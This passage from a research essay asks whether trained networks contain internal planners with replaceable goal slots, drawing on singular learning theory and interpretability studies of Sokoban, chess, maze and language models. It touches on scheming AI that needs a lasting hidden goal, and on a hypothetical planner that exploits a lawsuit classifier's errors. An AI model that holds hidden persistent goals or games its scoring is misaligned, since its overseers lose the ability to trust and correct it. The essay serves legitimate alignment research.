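At 100 goals, the search in the example has 3,500 fewer effective parameters than the library, so its λ is lower by 1,750. This advantage is decisive only if the two designs are almost equally accurate. At a million training examples, the library has the lower free energy if its average loss is lower by more than 0.024. At a billion examples, a difference of 0.00004 is enough. If the network has to cut the search short, the search's average loss could easily be higher by that much.

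Accuracy can also favour search. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis pointed out that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that if failure is fatal, the pressure towards generality is direct. In terms of free energy, this argument concerns loss rather than λ. In the network with 20 goals, the search's λ is 250 higher than the library's. If 1% of training examples involve goals outside the library, and each failure adds 1 to the loss, these failures add 10,000 to the library's free energy at a million examples, while its lower λ reduces it by only about 3,450. The search is then favoured even though it is less degenerate.

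This may be a better argument for search than the one from degeneracy, but it requires training data that continually include new problems that a library cannot solve by recombining its rules.

The final premise, that gradient training favours lower λ, has only partial support (see the previous section). In every run of the mouse experiment, after the network had learned to go directly to the cheese, the estimate of λ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed. Training seems to have moved towards a more degenerate way of computing the same behaviour, as the argument requires. The estimates do not show whether the network was merging duplicated routines or simplifying in some other way.

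Moving from a library to a search would be a larger change. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search algorithm may not help at all until a significant part of it is in place, which would make it hard to reach by training in small steps.

Researchers in singular learning theory do not generally infer from it that networks will contain clean planners. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues expect that the programs networks learn will often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics.

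### Four things that tasks can share

At least four designs involve shared structure, and only one of them has a goal slot. Yet people who argue for search often treat any sign of sharing as support.

| Design | What the tasks share | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Shared world model | Predictions of what each action does | Spread through separate policies |
| Shared heuristics | Rules that suit many goals | In the choice of rules |
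| Search with a built-in goal | The planner | In the weights that evaluate plans |
| Search with a goal slot | The planner | In a separate representation that the planner reads |

The best theoretical result concerns world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and choose actions in a finite environment whose state they can fully observe. Some goals consist of a sequence of sub-goals, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth D, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses can work out the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

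√(2P(1 − P) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and a series of these choices narrows down the probability of a transition. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.011 at depth 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell with depth at the predicted rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything or that act partly at random, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

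Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem holds for any architecture, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal and shares nothing between goals. It therefore does not establish whether a capable agent reuses one model, has a library of heuristics or runs a search. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode a world model, so the result depends on goals that take several steps.

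A world model is still a likely candidate for reuse, because facts about the environment stay the same when the goal changes, and every policy that depends on them could use one copy. But once a network has such a model, any design can use it, so the model adds the same complexity to every design and does not favour search.

### When a separate goal pays

A network could run a search and still have its goal built into the search. *Scheming AIs* describes a common picture in which a system has a goal-achieving engine and a goal slot, and changing the slot's contents immediately redirects the engine to a new goal. For degeneracy to favour this arrangement, the slot has to reduce the effective parameter count.

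Suppose a linear planner has 50 internal settings that depend on the goal. One design stores the 50 settings separately for each goal. Another stores five numbers per goal in a slot and computes the settings from them with 250 shared weights. The shared weights can undo any invertible linear change to how the five numbers represent goals, which gives 25 free directions. With G goals, the slot design therefore has 250 + 5G − 25 effective parameters if G is at least 5. With fewer goals, it has 50G, because there are only that many settings to constrain. Separate storage always has 50G, so the slot lowers the count only when there are more than five goals.

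| Goals | Settings stored separately | Settings computed from a slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 325 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 725 |

With one goal, the slot doesn't change the count because its extra parameters are free to vary, so the argument gives no reason to expect a slot. The slot reduces the count only when there are more goals than numbers in the slot, and only if the goals are similar enough for five numbers to determine all 50 settings. A slot of this size could not represent 100 goals whose settings varied independently.

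Wentworth's recursion argument does not show that a planner's outermost goal has a slot. The argument is that a planner that divides problems into parts sets itself a series of sub-goals, even when training supplies only one goal. *Searching for Search* makes the same point. A slot that holds the current sub-goal could therefore be useful. But the final goal could still be built into the circuitry that decides which sub-goals to set, and changing the slot's content would then redirect one step of the plan without changing the plan's overall purpose. Wentworth drew a similar distinction in his exchange with the critic of A*, where he said that retargeting such a system would require changing the goal of the outermost search and leaving the searches inside it free to pursue their sub-goals.

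When training does supply many goals, they usually come through the input, as when a user gives a language model an instruction. A goal slot could then save more parameters than it uses, but it would hold whatever the current input asks for. The network needs weights that translate instructions into goals, but it does not need a goal that persists between instructions. A scheming system needs a goal that extends beyond the current task and persists while the system follows instructions. Even if networks save parameters by reading goals from the input, this does not make such a lasting goal more likely.

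Even a lasting internal objective might not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. This search has an explicit, replaceable objective, but the plans depend largely on what the language model tends to propose. If the model proposed vastly more plans, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than cunning ways to prevent lawsuits. Wentworth agreed that a system could pursue power without an internal search, but he was more sceptical of Belrose's view that search is usually harmless, at least for general-purpose search.

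## Evidence of search and heuristics in trained networks

Interpretability researchers have looked for planners in networks that play Sokoban, solve mazes and choose chess moves. Training does produce planners in some of these networks, but it is less clear whether it also produces a goal slot. Researchers have changed the route a Sokoban network takes to its targets without replacing its goal. They have also partly changed where a maze network goes, but those experiments did not establish that the network plans.

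### A planner in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game well. The standard version has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state between moves. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it is not given a model of how moves change the board.

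In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that behaves as if it plans. Its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first image of a level ten times before moving. They found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation. They could also predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal state. The network has only 1.28 million parameters (*Pacing Outside the Box*, 2024).

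Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that solved 97.3% of new levels of a box-pushing game. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict for each square the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, and their predictions joined up into routes. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often changed after running into an obstacle. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate.

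To test whether these plans control behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
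|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore affects what the network does. But the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still went to the targets.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high activation at a square usually means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so their larger number does not fully explain the difference.

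The weights between path channels extend a path one square at a time, from the box towards the target and from the target towards the box. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can grow. If two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a test of the erasing step, forcing the negative activations to be positive stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

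This is a general procedure rather than a store of solutions. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its paths faded out on much larger ones. After the researchers multiplied some of its recurrent weights by 1.2, it solved a level enlarged to 40 × 40. (A small probe had to replace the output layer, which accepts only the original board size.)

Moving the targets on the board redirects this planner, because the target positions come from the network's input, and a few channels mostly track them. But the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the weights that start the paths. The reported interventions changed moves, routes and how far plans could extend, but none gave the network a different kind of goal.

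Part of the network's goal is also inseparable from its planning process. Training penalized the network 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, but its path channels do not represent a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two. The network has no stored preference for short routes that an editor could replace, because the preference comes from how fast paths grow.

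They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. The online announcement of the earlier work, also called *Pacing Outside the Box*, uses the same term but adds that the network may not behave as a utility maximiser. The account of the mechanism is incomplete, as Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

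### Look-ahead and its limits in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. Without the search, the network still plays at about grandmaster strength. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network, a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, considers future moves internally. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

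The transformer keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the correct move became. The most informative square was the one where the player's second move would land. Replacing its activations in one middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

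These results show look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so depends heavily on the position.

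Other studies find many specialised pattern detectors in chess networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports internal features that correspond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues divided a newer Leela network into sparse features and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate by the queen a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern.

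Look-ahead and heuristics can also conflict inside one network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer found the solution but the final output was wrong. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by similar criteria. In the failed puzzles, its look-ahead worked much as usual, but later layers replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. Steering the network against its preference for safety recovered the solution in 71.7% of the failed puzzles.

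The network also predicts who will win, and in 97% of the failed puzzles that prediction favoured the correct move over the one it played. So even if someone found a replaceable goal inside the look-ahead, replacing it might not change the network's behaviour, because later heuristics can override the result. None of these chess experiments replaced winning with another goal.

### Moving the target in a maze

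*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to change a network's goal by changing its internals. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and was trained on mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top-right part. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Predictions of its choice based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes divide were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

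About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at the position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and averaged the probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had that probability, the network would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% of the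 time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all eleven, though it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. According to an online post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the edit worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere.

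Editing the cheese channels redirects the network, as editing a goal slot would, but it changes where the network represents the cheese and not its tendency to approach cheese. With a full goal slot, an editor could make the same network seek something else, such as the nearest dead end. The attraction to the corner also remained and competed with the edited location. The experiments do not show that the network searches for a route, since it could be following local rules that depend on where the cheese is.

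If the eleven cheese channels carry nearly the same information, their activations are close to linearly dependent, which would leave some of the weights applied to them free to vary. Mini and colleagues did not measure this, so having eleven channels instead of one does not establish whether the design has a low λ.

Some researchers hope to align an AI system by finding its internal search and giving it a new goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* treats this as a baseline for other methods, but one commenter doubts that the systems that matter will contain a retargetable search.

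### Planned rhymes and bags of heuristics

Language models can prepare for words they have not yet written. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhymed verse, represented possible rhyme words before starting the line that would end with one of them. When they substituted another word in this internal representation, the model wrote a line that led to the new word. The rhyme word is a replaceable target, but it lasts for one line and serves a larger task set by the user, so this is closer to a slot for a sub-goal than a slot for a final goal. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights, like theirs, applies to all inputs.

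Networks trained on tasks with compact rules do not always learn compact solutions. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers trained on orbits could predict the paths of planets but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to related tasks. Jenner and colleagues mention that networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello learn to track the board. But tracking the current position provides only the shared world model described in the previous section, which any design can use.

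These results are evidence against the assumption that training always finds the shortest program. They do not show whether heuristics have a higher or lower λ than a general algorithm, because program length does not determine λ.

### Does planning depend on reusing weights over time?

The most detailed account of a learned planner comes from a recurrent network, as the argument from reuse would suggest, but a network can do something like planning without recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a non-recurrent network of 24 sequential blocks to play Sokoban. Their probes found plans in this network too, and the plans became more accurate from layer to layer. Predictions about boxes improved until about layer 10 and predictions about the player until about layer 16, as if the network planned the box pushes first and the player's path second. Editing these representations changed the network's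 route, although the edits had to be four times as strong as in the main experiment. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary.

They also trained two recurrent networks that each apply nine layers of computation per move. One runs a single layer nine times, and the other runs nine separate layers once each. Both keep their state between moves and were trained for 100 million steps.

| Network | New levels solved | Extra medium-difficulty levels solved after five idle steps |
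|---|---|---|
| One layer, run nine times | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Nine layers, run once each | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Both networks showed signs of planning, but the one with more reuse within each move solved fewer levels and gained less from extra time. This does not show that reuse hurts planning in general, because the nine-layer network has far more parameters and longer training might have narrowed the gap. But the comparison gives no sign that planning appears more readily when one set of weights performs all the computation.

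The chess transformer suggests how a network without recurrence might search. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers, with between one and two heads per layer for each kind of piece. Blocking these heads from carrying information about a future move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The repeated heads may be the copies at different depths predicted in the section on reuse. However, they probably also do simpler jobs, and nobody has shown that they are copies in any stricter sense.

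Even the recurrent planner has duplicate channels, using 20 for the four directions in which a box can move. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, a path can grow only one square per convolution, so spreading it over several layers makes it grow faster. Second, separate channels for near and distant moves allow two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

The architecture also provides much of the reuse in these Sokoban networks. On Bush and colleagues' 8 × 8 board, the nine weights that link one channel to another are used at all 64 squares and in all three passes. Separate weights for each square and pass would require 9 × 64 × 3 = 1,728 numbers. Training could not have undone this sharing, so a planner that appears in such a network is weak evidence that training favours reuse where sharing is optional.

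The task also matters. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the same kind of network showed little sign of representing its whole future path, though probes could read out roughly where it would go over the next 16 steps. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Search written out in text

A language model that writes out its reasoning can propose a plan, criticise it and try another without having a search procedure inside a single pass through the network. Wentworth's 2024 assessment that this kind of search worked poorly is out of date. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason in text, which learned to correct its own mistakes as it reasoned. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* was describing AI systems as increasingly capable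 and autonomous, while methods for explaining their internal mechanisms had fallen behind.

Success of this kind is evidence of search in the combined system of model and text, but not of a goal slot inside the model. Suppose a user asks a model for a route to Seattle. The word "Seattle" stays in the text, where the model can read it at every step, and changing it to "Denver" changes the plan. The same would happen if the model contained a large set of heuristics that each read the destination from the text and produced a sensible next step.

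A test for an internal goal slot would edit a representation inside the model and leave the text unchanged. The model would then have to pursue the new goal competently over many steps and in varied tasks, even though the written instruction still gave the old one. The edited representation would also have to persist across instructions to show that the goal belonged to the model and not to the current request.

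### What a test of degeneracy would require

Finding a planner in a trained network shows that training can produce one, but not why it did. In the Sokoban network, the mutual suppression between competing routes appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and path-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random starts. Training clearly reaches a planner easily in this architecture. It could have favored the planner because it had a lower λ, solved more levels, or had parts that each helped as soon as they appeared.

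To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare λ between a planner and a collection of heuristics that performs as well in the same architecture. Nobody appears to have done this. The studies of planning do not report λ. Elliott and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese experiment estimates it, but for policies that earn different rewards, and its open grid requires no search.

All five Sokoban networks seem to plan, so they cannot be used to compare planning with heuristics. Researchers would first have to train a network that relies on heuristics, perhaps by using levels with little variety, and then check with probes and interventions that it does not plan. Its loss would have to closely match that of a planning network, and the two networks would have to give the same outputs on the comparison data.
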